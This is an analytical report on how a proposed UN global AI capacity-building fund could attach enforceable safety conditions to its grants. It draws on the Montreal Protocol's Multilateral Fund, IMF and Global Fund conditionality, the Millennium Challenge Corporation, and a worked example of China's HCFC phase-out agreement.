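# Designing a global AI fund with enforceable safety conditions

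## The funds compared and the proposal for a global AI fund

An international fund collects money from governments and other contributors and pays it to recipient countries for an agreed purpose, such as vaccinating children or cutting pollution. Since 2024 the United Nations has been working towards such a fund for artificial intelligence (AI). It would help developing countries obtain computing power, data and trained people, which are now mostly in a few countries and companies. Some of the AI systems built with this money could do harm, and funders can ask for precautions in return. The question is whether an international fund can attach enforceable safety conditions to its money and keep the consent of the countries it pays.

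A condition is something a recipient must do, or not do, to receive or keep money. A safety condition is meant to reduce harm from AI systems, for example by requiring the recipient to report incidents or test a system before public use. A condition is enforceable only if someone can find out whether the recipient met it and the recipient stands to lose something if it did not. Even if a condition is enforceable, a government that dislikes the terms can refuse the money or get its AI from a rival supplier that asks for less.

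The usual example of a fund that has managed both is the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Ozone and the Multilateral Fund

A thin layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying this layer. CFCs are so stable that they reach the ozone layer intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly a third.

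Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, in 1987. It originally required developed countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Amendments and adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country's compliance depends on one number a year for each group of chemicals.

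Article 5 of the Protocol gave a later timetable to developing countries with low consumption per person, now known as "Article 5 countries". They had to freeze CFC consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. Later timetables cover the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Since the Kigali Amendment of 2016, these include hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but warm the climate. Most Article 5 countries froze HFC consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045.

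Despite the extra time, China and India, where hundreds of millions of households had yet to buy a first refrigerator, stayed outside the Protocol and wanted help with the cost of joining. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

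The fund pays the agreed incremental cost of compliance, which is how much more the cleaner option costs than what the recipient would have spent anyway. When a refrigerator factory changes its gas, for example, the fund pays for new charging equipment and some retraining, but not for the factory itself. Developed countries replenish the fund every three years, and their contributions follow the scale that the UN uses for its own budget. For 2024 to 2026 they agreed on $965 million.

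An Executive Committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from developed countries governs the fund. Four international agencies, including the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, carry out the projects. The Committee approves a multi-year grant for a national phase-out plan and releases it in instalments, called tranches. It releases each tranche after an agreed check, mainly of whether national consumption stayed below that year's limit.

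A country that joined the Protocol accepted a legal duty to cut consumption, and the fund then paid for those cuts. When the Committee holds back a tranche because consumption was too high, it applies a limit that the recipient had agreed to.

### The later climate funds

Five later funds have taken up parts of the same model for climate change and other environmental problems.

The Global Environment Facility pays the extra cost of projects with worldwide environmental benefits. It began in 1991 as a pilot programme at the World Bank and took its present form in 1994. Its 32-member Council has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and 2 from the former Eastern bloc.

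Contributor governments and the multilateral development banks launched the Climate Investment Funds in 2008 to finance clean energy and climate resilience on a large scale. Committees with equal numbers of contributor and recipient governments run the funds.

The Adaptation Fund helps developing countries protect themselves against the effects of warming. It dates from a 2001 decision under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Most of its 16 Board members come from developing countries.

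The Green Climate Fund, which governments agreed to set up in 2010, pays for both cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate. Developed and developing countries each hold 12 of its 24 Board seats.

The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, agreed in 2022 and launched in 2023, helps vulnerable countries deal with climate harm that they could not prevent. Developing countries hold 14 of its 26 Board seats and developed countries 12.

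Developing countries hold at least half the seats in five of the six funds, and very nearly half on the Climate Investment Funds' committees. Contributors provide the money but cannot outnumber the recipients.

### Additionality, approval and disbursement

Two questions come up whenever anyone tries to judge what a fund has achieved: whether the money changed anything, and whether it arrived.

"Additionality", the technical word for the change, has two meanings that people often confuse. An action has project additionality if it would not have happened without the money. A grant for a hospital computer has none if the health ministry had already ordered the computer. Money has financial additionality if it adds to existing aid rather than being relabelled from it. If a government gives $10 million to a new AI fund by taking $10 million out of its health aid, developing countries receive no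 more aid in total.

Approval is a fund's decision to grant money, and disbursement is the actual payment, which can come years later. If a fund approves $20 million for a country in 2026 and makes its first payment in 2028, it disburses nothing in between, though its annual report may well highlight the approved $20 million. The delay also helps a fund enforce its conditions, because it can withhold money that it has approved but not yet paid, while money already paid is very hard to get back. Paying in tranches keeps some of the grant within the fund's control, but the recipient has to wait for the rest.

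### From a recommendation to a $1–3 billion fund

The AI proposal started with the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. The group's final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every region would have enough capacity to adapt models to local needs and join international work on AI. The same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account. The UN page that tracks this commitment, *Objective 5.9*, lists it as completed, but this refers to a report to the General Assembly, and the fund does not exist.

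Guterres submitted that report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), in July 2025 as document A/79/966. It is still the fullest description of the fund. Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity and describes a path to each tier. Parts of these paths concern rights and risk, and these parts are important for safety conditions.

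| Tier | Where a country stands | What the path to this tier includes on rights and risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | No national AI strategy or no clear plan to carry it out; unreliable power and connections; little usable data | (starting point) |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government; first pilots in health, education and farming | Taking part in work on international AI norms, including human rights law |
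| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-scale computing such as a national data centre; start-ups emerging | Governance frameworks with ethical and human rights foundations |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI in public services and business | Laws on discrimination, privacy, security and accountability |
| 4, "AI developers" | Trains large models of its own | Laws that manage existing and emerging risks |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0, and on tier 1 "as appropriate". Guterres estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years and help some of them towards tier 2. The goal is a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning basic skills, computing, data and models, plus a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed,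 landlocked or small islands. An even split among them would give each $11 million to $33 million, and a smaller first group would get more per country.

The case for project additionality is fairly good at this level. Returns in tier 0 and tier 1 countries are usually too low to attract private investors, so a grant there is less likely to pay for something that a company would have built anyway. Guterres also points out that even if the $60 billion fund announced at a 2025 African summit reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still have no funding. The United Nations report gives much less attention to financial additionality. It says the new fund should be "complementary" to existing UN funds, which guards against overlap, but a contributor would not have to show that its money was new.

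Contributions would be voluntary and come mainly from governments and philanthropies. Guterres suggests that large technology platforms might donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion, the fund's upper target, would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. As a precedent, Guterres cites the airline ticket charge behind Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, which is less than the AI fund's upper target after almost two decades, and governments collected it as a tax rather than relying on donations.

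A steering committee of "donors, relevant United Nations system entities and other stakeholders, including representatives of beneficiaries" would guide the fund's operations. Independent technical panels would assess the investments, and an advisory group would hear from smaller donors and civil society. The number of seats and the voting rule are undecided. Recipients are only one group among the "other stakeholders", whereas the Multilateral Fund gives donors and recipients seven seats each.

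Guterres proposes paying out the money through both ordinary and performance-based grants, with the latter modelled on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The Global Fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. A national committee in each country designs the programme, an independent panel of experts reviews it, and further payments depend on whether the country reaches its targets and uses the money properly. The Global Fund checks this through an independent inspector general and monitoring on the ground.

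The AI fund would keep the national committees, the expert panel and the payments tied to milestones. The list of features to carry over omits the inspector general and instead includes "transparent performance metrics for AI capacity development". Elsewhere in the document, Guterres recommends independent evaluations and a public annual report. These measures would probably show whether a country had trained its engineers, but they are less effective than an inspector general at catching a government that misreports.

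### What the proposal contains on safety

The United Nations report sets no safety condition for recipients, though several passages come close. Guterres writes that the minimum capacity should allow "impactful and safe experimentation with AI" and that national strategies should identify where safeguards are needed. In his view, officials should also learn to govern AI responsibly and to write guidelines for industry that take account of risk and human rights. Donated resources such as computing time should go to countries on request, in line with their own strategies and with "shared normative commitments", which he does not define. The safeguards he mentions for digital currencies and debt relief are meant to protect the money.

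No payment in these passages depends on safety. A recipient would not have to test a system before the public used it, report an incident, or let anyone inspect how it used the computing power, and it would not lose money for deploying something dangerous. The milestones all concern capacity. The examples for debt relief are typical: a minimum of computing infrastructure, a certain number of trained professionals, and a national strategy by a set date. A country could meet them all, collect every payment, and put an untested diagnostic system into its hospitals without breaking any term in the proposal.

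The table of tiers has a similar gap. It lists laws to manage emerging risks only on the path to tier 4, for countries that train large models and would not receive money from the fund. The steps for countries that would receive money are taking part in discussions of norms and, later, having a governance framework with ethical foundations. In a speech at the UN in September 2025, Guterres told governments that the financing options would also help narrow the divide in "safety standards". The proposal would help countries become able to contribute to writing those standards, but it would not make payment conditional on meeting them.

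There are reasonable explanations for this. Governments asked for ways to raise and spend money voluntarily, so a paper full of obligations would have gone beyond the request. Guterres also commits the fund to national ownership, a principle that recipients value but that fits badly with safety rules from outside. And the document sets out options, so whoever drafts the grant agreements could still add terms. Payment against milestones works the same way whether the milestone is a trained workforce or a working incident-reporting office.

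A treaty obligation behind the grant terms is harder to add. Countries that receive grants under the Montreal Protocol have already accepted its limits. No worldwide treaty on AI sets comparable limits, so a safety condition in an AI grant would need its own justification.

### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

After the 2025 report Guterres promised consultations with governments and possible funders. The sum then settled at the top of the range. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that "our target is 3 billion US dollars", and called this less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. (The name has been less steady. Global Fund for AI, Global Fund on AI and Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building all refer to the same proposal.)

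Guterres said on 6 July 2026 that recommendations for the fund would go to the General Assembly "shortly" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He was speaking in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all member states. He put private investment in AI infrastructure in the previous year at almost half a trillion dollars, and $3 billion is about 0.6% of that. Eleven days later in Shanghai, the recommendations were still coming soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

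As of early December, no recommendations and no pledge to the fund seem to have been made public, though a document that reached the Assembly in the past few weeks could have escaped notice. On 11 November, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, listed the fund among the initiatives that the next Secretary-General will have to build on after Guterres leaves office at the end of December. On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where officials had expected pledges. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still describes the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". The summit's closing declaration urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but Xinhua's report, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework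 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), mentions neither a sum nor the fund.

Bridgetown did advance work on safety. Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral AI risk management framework within a year, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said of the idea beforehand in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework to build up their own safety institutions.

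The UN now has a proposed fund and a proposed set of safety rules, but neither includes the other. A conditional AI fund would in effect join them, which might suit recipients as well as contributors. By Gill's figures, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, so a duty to report AI incidents would mean little in most poor countries unless it came with money for a team.

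Recipients also have demands. The *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls for the fund to be established and for developing countries to control how others mine their national data. At Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a country to be able to shut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, which she said "has to be a condition of the sale", as allAfrica reported. These conditions would bind AI suppliers. If the fund backed them, recipients might be more willing to accept conditions in return.

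The contributors are the more immediate difficulty. The United States has historically been the largest contributor to the Multilateral Fund. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records that in September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That objection would apply more strongly to a fund with enforceable conditions than to the voluntary one now proposed. A new Secretary-General could take up the proposal again at the second Global Dialogue, which is due in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

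## When a condition on money changes what a government does

The drafters of the UN AI fund's grant agreements could add a safety condition in a single clause. A government that already wants the safeguard will probably comply, whatever the penalty. Whether any other government complies depends on how much it would lose by breaking the condition and how much it would gain.

### What a recipient stands to lose

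The comparison fits on one line. A recipient that goes by its own costs and benefits keeps a condition when

**p × q × M + L > G**

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects a breach, and *q* is the chance that the fund acts on a detected breach. *M* is the money still to be paid, *L* is any other loss the breach would bring, and *G* is what the recipient gains from the breach. Compliance leverage is the left side compared with the right.

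Suppose a fund has yet to pay a country $20 million, and losing that money is the only penalty for breaching a condition. The condition requires the health ministry to test a diagnostic system before hospitals use it, and skipping the tests would save $6 million. If the fund has a 0.5 chance of noticing a breach and a 0.4 chance of then withholding the money, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × $20 million, or $4 million, so the ministry can expect to gain $2 million by skipping the tests. If both chances are 0.9, the expected loss rises to $16.2 million and skipping the tests should leave the ministry $10.2 million worse off, even though the grant and the condition are the same.

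The chance that a government is penalized for a breach is the chance that the fund detects it multiplied by the chance that the fund then acts, so good inspectors cannot make up for a fund that rarely acts on breaches. If a fund detects every breach but acts on only one in ten, the expected loss on $20 million is just $2 million.

Leverage also shrinks as the fund pays. The table follows the same $20 million through four equal tranches.

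| Tranches already paid | Money still to come | Expected loss with chances of 0.5 and 0.4 | Expected loss with chances of 0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $4 million | $16.2 million |
| 1 | $15 million | $3 million | $12.15 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $2 million | $8.1 million |
| 3 | $5 million | $1 million | $4.05 million |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Even with the stricter fund, a ministry that stands to gain $6 million has reason to break the condition once the third tranche has arrived. If the fund made the final tranche larger than about $7.4 million, the expected loss would stay above $6 million until the last payment, but the country would have to wait longer for its money. After the last payment, only the other losses remain. This matters for duties that ought to last for years, such as reporting AI incidents.

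Those other losses can be considerable. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble, and when a government breaks its terms, investors may lose confidence in the country too, as *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) points out. A country that breaks a funder's terms may also lose its chance of another grant. But these losses are smaller if funders forgive broken terms. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, by the same researchers, observes that countries routinely fail to carry out the reforms they agreed with the IMF and frequently return to start again. If a country can expect a new loan in two years, it loses less from having the old one cancelled than the formula suggests.

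*M* should also include only the money the fund would actually withhold. A threat to cancel everything may be less believable than a smaller cut fixed in advance, like the one set by the penalty clause in the Multilateral Fund's agreements.

### Asking before paying, and paying for results

A fund can avoid part of the problem by asking for the change before it pays. The IMF calls such steps "prior actions". In the Philippines in the 1990s, it wanted changes to oil pricing and tax policy before it would complete its reviews, and each change needed the approval of the country's Congress.

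When a government must meet a condition before receiving any money, the whole grant is at stake, and the fund can enforce the condition by not paying. Enforcing a promise about later conduct depends on the fund's willingness to stop payments it has already approved. Kenya agreed to the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years and went back on it each time after receiving the aid, according to *Does Conditionality Work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2011). Even with an upfront condition, a government can reverse the reform once the money has arrived.

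European Union enlargement is probably the most successful case of requiring reforms before giving the reward. Candidates must meet standards in areas as varied as courts, minority rights and corporate governance before they join. Membership is worth much more than ordinary aid, and richer members cannot cut the payments at will once a country has joined. Aid agencies can rarely offer a reward that large. Öhler and colleagues note that even this incentive weakens when membership looks distant or doubtful, as it does for Turkey.

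Conditions can also apply to either a policy or a result. A fund might require a law that obliges hospitals to report AI failures, or it might require that hospitals actually report them within three days. Passing the law is within the government's control and easy to check, but the government can pass it and never apply it. Reporting is harder to fake, but results in general also depend on luck. For example, a drought can make a government miss a growth target that it did everything to meet.

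In *Redesigning Conditionality* (1997), the economist Paul Collier and colleagues argued for tying aid to results. Donors were by then paying in shorter instalments against increasingly detailed lists of reforms. Collier and colleagues thought this would inevitably lead donors to buy reforms one by one, which would leave governments with no policy of their own and make the reforms less credible. They wanted donors to assess a few major outcomes, such as growth, after the fact and to adjust for influences outside the government's control.

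### Why funds pay anyway

Also in 1997, Collier summed up the aim of aid conditions as "aid buys reform" and added, "Unfortunately, it does no such thing". Donors were much of the reason, which the formula represents as a low *q*.

*The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson 2006) traces the problem to what taxpayers in a donor country can see. They can see the size of the aid budget but have no direct experience of a clinic abroad, so politicians and agencies concentrate on how much they spend. At Sida, the Swedish aid agency, only 2% of staff in one survey said that promotion depended on how well past projects had performed. In many of its country departments, as much as 40% of the year's payments went out in the last two months of the budget cycle. An agency usually has no other use for money it has committed to a country, so an official who withholds it saves nothing and may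 receive a smaller budget the following year. An AI fund that measured its success by the number of countries it had moved out of tier 0 would put its staff under similar pressure.

Donors also want to help, and cutting off a government that breaks its word takes money from schools and patients too. The government knows this, and if it expects aid to continue as long as its people need it, it can take the threat less seriously. It may even have less reason to reduce poverty itself.

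The political scientist Randall Stone found that the IMF punished non-compliance significantly less when a country mattered to the United States. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* likewise reports that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions. But Reinsberg and colleagues found that neither a country's record of voting with the United States at the UN nor a temporary seat on the Security Council was significantly linked to the permanent breakdown of its IMF programme. These findings could all be right if allies benefit in other ways. The researchers' summary of their work in The Conversation, *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable*, says that friends of powerful donors regain access to loans much faster.

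Detection can be just as weak. Tanzania's donors paid for school books through what they thought was one ministry, but three were involved, and on average only about 20% of the money paid out reached the schools. After Norwegian media reported this, Norway's Auditor General began to investigate whether the embassy should have kept paying when it knew of leakage and incomplete reports. Such an investigation gives officials a reason to withhold money, and the budget cycle gives them no such reason.

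Svensson had proposed a more systematic remedy in *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it* (2003). Donors would commit money to a group of countries and pay each according to its performance relative to the others. If five countries share $100 million, any money that one forfeits goes to the other four. The official can then withhold money from one country without leaving the budget unspent, and the other four governments would like to receive it. Comparing countries also helps to separate bad luck from bad faith, because a shock that hits all five does not change their ranking. The weakness is that a country with no chance of doing well may not try.

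### IMF and World Bank loans

Svensson examined 200 structural adjustment programmes, which are loans that require economic reforms, to test whether donors pay even when governments don't reform. If donors had enforced their terms, governments that reformed should have received a larger share of the promised money. Svensson found no correlation between reform and the share paid, but called the evidence preliminary.

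*Conditionality and Aid Effectiveness Re-evaluated* gives the main answer to this scepticism. It accepts that conditions will not produce lasting reform in an unwilling country, but argues that donors can still influence policy by supporting reform instead of trying to force it. This is a good argument for paying for incident-response teams in countries that want them, but it does not show how to get a ministry to run tests it would rather skip.

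Donors do sometimes punish governments for breaking conditions. The IMF has often withheld money, and governments still broke its terms. IMF staff review each programme at set intervals, often every three or six months. If a government has missed a binding condition, the Executive Board can waive it. Otherwise the review stalls and the payments stop. Reinsberg and colleagues studied 668 programmes approved between 1980 and 2009, and found that 371 of them (56%) had been interrupted in this way. Of those, 241 never resumed. These figures exclude breaches that the Board waived.

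Perhaps the conditions were impossible to meet. Reinsberg and colleagues argue that many IMF programmes are "unimplementable by design". The regional department drafts a programme, and other departments then add conditions on the subjects they care about. Staff would rather accept these additions than take a dispute to senior management. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's historian said that everybody recognised it was impossible to fulfil them all.

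The statistics support this argument. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions was associated with a rise of at least 2.4% in the likelihood that a programme would break down permanently. A second analysis, intended to get closer to cause and effect, compared countries that usually face many conditions with countries that usually face few, as the number of IMF programmes worldwide rose and fell. In that analysis, the increase was at least 11.5%.

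The two explanations reinforce each other. A long list of conditions makes compliance harder, which raises *G*. It also leads governments to expect waivers, which lowers *q*, and many sign because they expect them. Timothy Geithner, then a senior IMF official, asked whether the IMF had been both too tough and too accommodating, first making unrealistic demands and then accepting failure to meet them. A fund that wants countries to keep its safety conditions has good reason to set only a few.

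These data are fairly old. The IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* covers 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024. IMF staff presented it to civil society groups in July 2025, and the Board concluded it in September 2026. Oxfam (2026) responded that the IMF was taking a step back towards "the dark era of structural adjustment" by asking for large spending cuts all at once. Under the formula, a lender has a motive to ask for the hardest steps early, because its leverage is greatest before it has paid. But if those steps hurt ordinary people, the government has more to gain by abandoning them.

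### The Millennium Challenge Corporation

The United States tried something close to Svensson's tournament. In 2002 President George W. Bush announced the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an aid agency that would give large grants only to poor countries that were already comparatively well governed. To qualify, a country had to score above the median for its income group on at least half the indicators in each of three categories: governance, investment in people, and economic freedom. It also had to score above the median on control of corruption. For the first 20 countries to sign, the grants averaged 6% of a year's national income.

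Öhler and colleagues tested whether countries fought corruption harder to qualify. They expected the incentive to be strongest just below the median, where a modest improvement could win a grant, so they compared 14 countries in the second-lowest quarter of the corruption scores with 48 other poor countries, before and after the announcement. The index runs from −2.5 to +2.5, and higher is better. The 14 countries' scores fell by 0.12 between 2000 and 2002, then rose by 0.09 between 2002 and 2004, while the rest moved slightly the other way. Combining these changes gives an estimated effect of 0.27.

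By the same calculation, the effect fell to 0.20 for 2004 to 2006 and to 0.14 for 2006 to 2008, when it was only weakly significant. The decline fits the formula, because the reward had become smaller and less certain. The first grant agreement took effect only in July 2005, and the agency's 2010 budget was $1.1 billion, although Bush had promised $5 billion a year. Countries in the lowest quarter showed hardly any reliable improvement, presumably because the reward was out of reach.

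Countries that had already passed the test did not seem to try harder to keep passing it either. Choosing recipients strictly also did not make the MCC stricter with them afterwards. It suspended Yemen in late 2005 but few others, and its chief executive described sending "remediation letters" to partner countries that were slipping.

Fourteen countries is a small sample. Without the Solomon Islands, where the score collapsed and then recovered, the estimate from a comparison over longer periods falls from 0.36 to 0.24 and becomes only weakly significant. The index also measures perceptions of corruption, which may shift before anything else does. But the researchers did check whether low-scoring countries tend to recover anyway. They ran the same test on the years before the announcement and found no effect.

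Brookings' *Where has the Millennium Challenge Corporation succeeded and failed to incentivize reform* concludes that the agency's rules do not make governments carry out reforms they do not want. The rules work through "sympathetic interlocutors", officials who already favour reform and can use the prospect of a grant against their opponents. The agency's *MCC Effect* page reports that 92% of respondents in a survey believed the criteria had influenced reform in their country, which is compatible with this account. The prospect of money still has a real effect where such officials exist, because it makes complying politically easier, but the evidence gives little reason to expect one where nobody in government wants the reform.

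The pass-or-fail rule on corruption has its own critics. The Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, counted 85 instances, in 28 countries, between the 2004 and 2014 fiscal years in which a country could have lost eligibility because of its corruption score alone. Because the passing score is the median, a country whose own score hasn't changed can fail when other countries improve. The MCC's answer is that donors who give more can ask for more accountability. That is partly fair, but a government cannot plan around a passing score that depends on how other countries do.

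### The Global Fund

The Global Fund's record is the most relevant, since Guterres took its performance-based grants as his model. Fan, Duran and colleagues (2013), in *Performance-based financing at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria*, studied 508 grants from 2003 to 2012. Grants usually ran for two years and could continue for three more after a review. Staff measured results against targets, converted them into a letter grade, adjusted the grade by hand and used it to find a range for the next payment, but they could choose a sum outside that range.

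Ratings affected whether the Global Fund renewed a grant, but they did not predict how much a renewed grant received. Each additional point on the five-point scale was associated with a chance of renewal about 10 percentage points higher for HIV/AIDS grants and 17 percentage points higher for malaria grants, though there was no such link for tuberculosis. The best predictor of a renewed grant's size was how much it had received before. In score sheets from a few large recipients, at least 42% of the grants received a sum outside the range that their rating indicated.

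The Global Fund never meant performance to be the only criterion. It also gives priority to the countries with the most disease, and people could die if it cut a weak programme. Global Fund officials and others told the US Government Accountability Office, for its report *Global Health*, that a country's capacity to run a grant was an underlying factor in how well it did, so a strict rule would partly punish poverty. Fan and colleagues found no link between performance ratings and the amount of funding, even after allowing for disease burden and income. They proposed tying only part of the money to one simple measure of health coverage or outcomes, and having someone independent do the measuring.

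The independence matters because the data were weak. The Government Accountability Office found that many recipients had limited ability to monitor their own programmes, which raised questions about the information used to make funding decisions. Countries that are just starting to use AI will probably have the same trouble with incident reports.

Aidspan's *Study Links Global Fund Grant Performance to Possible Contributory Factors* found that grants tended to earn higher ratings in countries with relatively few other health donors. One explanation is that the Global Fund has less leverage over a government with other sources of money. The other is that a country with fewer donors spends less time on paperwork and has more time to run its clinics. Tanzania had to prepare about 2,000 reports a year for its donors, according to a World Bank count that Svensson cites.

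## How the Multilateral Fund ties each payment to verified cuts

Global Fund staff could decide after the event how much funding a country should lose for a poor rating. The Multilateral Fund settles the penalty before it pays anything, in a multi-year agreement between each recipient government and the Executive Committee. The agreement sets how much the country may consume each year, how much money it is due each year, who checks the figures before each payment, and how much money it can lose for every kilogram over the limit.

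China's first agreement on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) is a good example. Manufacturers adopted HCFCs as less damaging substitutes for CFCs, but HCFCs still harm the ozone layer, so the Protocol phases them out too. Article 5 countries had to freeze their consumption in 2013 and cut it by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025. They must end it by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040. China and the Committee agreed on terms in 2011 and replaced them in 2012 with the Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*. China would receive $270 million and cut its HCFC consumption to a sustained level of 16,978.9 ODP tonnes by January 2015.

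### ODP tonnes and the starting point

ODP stands for ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram of a chemical does to the ozone layer compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, one of the original CFCs. HCFC-22, the usual gas in older air conditioners, has a value of 0.055. HCFC-141b, which manufacturers use to make insulating foam, has a value of 0.11. Multiplying a chemical's weight by its value gives ODP tonnes, so a thousand tonnes of HCFC-22 count as 55 ODP tonnes and a thousand tonnes of HCFC-141b count as 110. For all 147 Article 5 countries together, EIA (2025) gives the latest HCFC figure as 12,857 ODP tonnes, or 218,555 tonnes by weight. (EIA is the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation that writes briefings for the Committee's meetings.)

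With this unit, one limit can cover several chemicals, and a government gets more credit for starting with the most harmful ones. In 2009 the Committee asked the agencies to put HCFC-141b projects first, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010). China's agreement follows that priority, covering 29% of the country's HCFC-141b but only 13% of its HCFC-22.

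The starting point is the level of consumption from which the fund counts the cuts it pays for. Under the Committee's 2010 rules, a government could choose its latest reported consumption or the average of its forecasts for 2009 and 2010. China's starting point was 18,865.44 ODP tonnes.

The fund then subtracts what it has paid for. For HCFC-22 alone, China started at 11,495.31 ODP tonnes. The new grant covered 1,443.73 of these and earlier projects covered 35.99, which left 10,015.59 for which China could ask for money later. China gave up any claim to money for consumption above that remainder. If factories that had converted with the fund's money went back to HCFC-22, China would have to pay for the second conversion itself, so that a government cannot get a second grant by letting the first one fail.

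The grant pays for removing a total of 3,386 ODP tonnes, at an average of about $80 per ODP kilogram. China's limit fell by only 1,887 ODP tonnes, and the difference presumably leaves room for growth in parts of the economy that the projects did not reach.

### China's limits and payments

The agreement's central table sets annual limits beside annual payments. The last column below follows from the dates on which consumption data become available.

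| Year | Treaty limit (ODP tonnes) | Limit in the agreement (ODP tonnes) | Payment due | Consumption limits the Committee could check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | none | none | $127.0 million | none |
| 2012 | none | none | $32.9 million | none |
| 2013 | 19,269.0 | 18,865.4 | $37.8 million | none |
| 2014 | 19,269.0 | 18,865.4 | $32.4 million | 2013 |
| 2015 | 17,342.1 | 16,978.9 | $39.9 million | 2013 and 2014 |

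The Committee considers each tranche at its last meeting of the year, when the latest full-year data are from the year before. It therefore could not check consumption against a limit until the end of 2014, and by then $197.7 million, or 73% of the grant, had already fallen due. No scheduled payment depended on consumption in 2015, the year of the agreement's main target.

The Fund paid so much early because a factory needs new equipment before it can stop using the old gas. But this meant it had lost most of its leverage before the first test, and only $72.3 million and the prospect of later grants remained. The Committee had recognized part of the problem in 2010, when it decided that future agreements should withhold the final tranche until countries had reported their 2013 consumption.

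### The checks before each tranche

China had to meet three conditions before the Committee released any tranche. It had to have stayed within every annual limit for which data were due. An independent body had to have verified this, unless the Committee waived verification. From late 2012, the government also had to confirm that it had an enforceable system of licences and quotas for HCFC imports, production and exports.

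Each industry had its own plan and received its money in tranches. Room air conditioning received $75 million, polyurethane foam $73 million, industrial and commercial refrigeration $61 million and another kind of foam $50 million, with small sums for solvents, servicing and coordination. Before an industry received its next tranche, inspectors had to visit a random sample of at least 5% of the production lines converted in the year under review, and the sample had to account for at least 10% of the consumption removed that year. China also had to report on its progress, submit a plan for the next period, and show that more than 20% of the previous tranche had been disbursed. The documents had to arrive eight weeks before the meeting, or twelve weeks for a tranche above $5 million.

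China could move money around within an industry's plan, but it needed the Committee's approval before adding or dropping activities worth more than 20% of the last tranche or $2.5 million, whichever was lower. It had to return any money left at the end.

Six outside bodies shared the work. The UN Development Programme, as lead agency, coordinated the plan, compiled the reports and arranged the inspection of converted lines. The World Bank, UNEP, the UN Industrial Development Organization, Germany and Japan were cooperating agencies, each responsible for part of the plan. The agencies received $19.8 million for their costs on top of the $270 million. An office of China's environment ministry managed the programme within the country.

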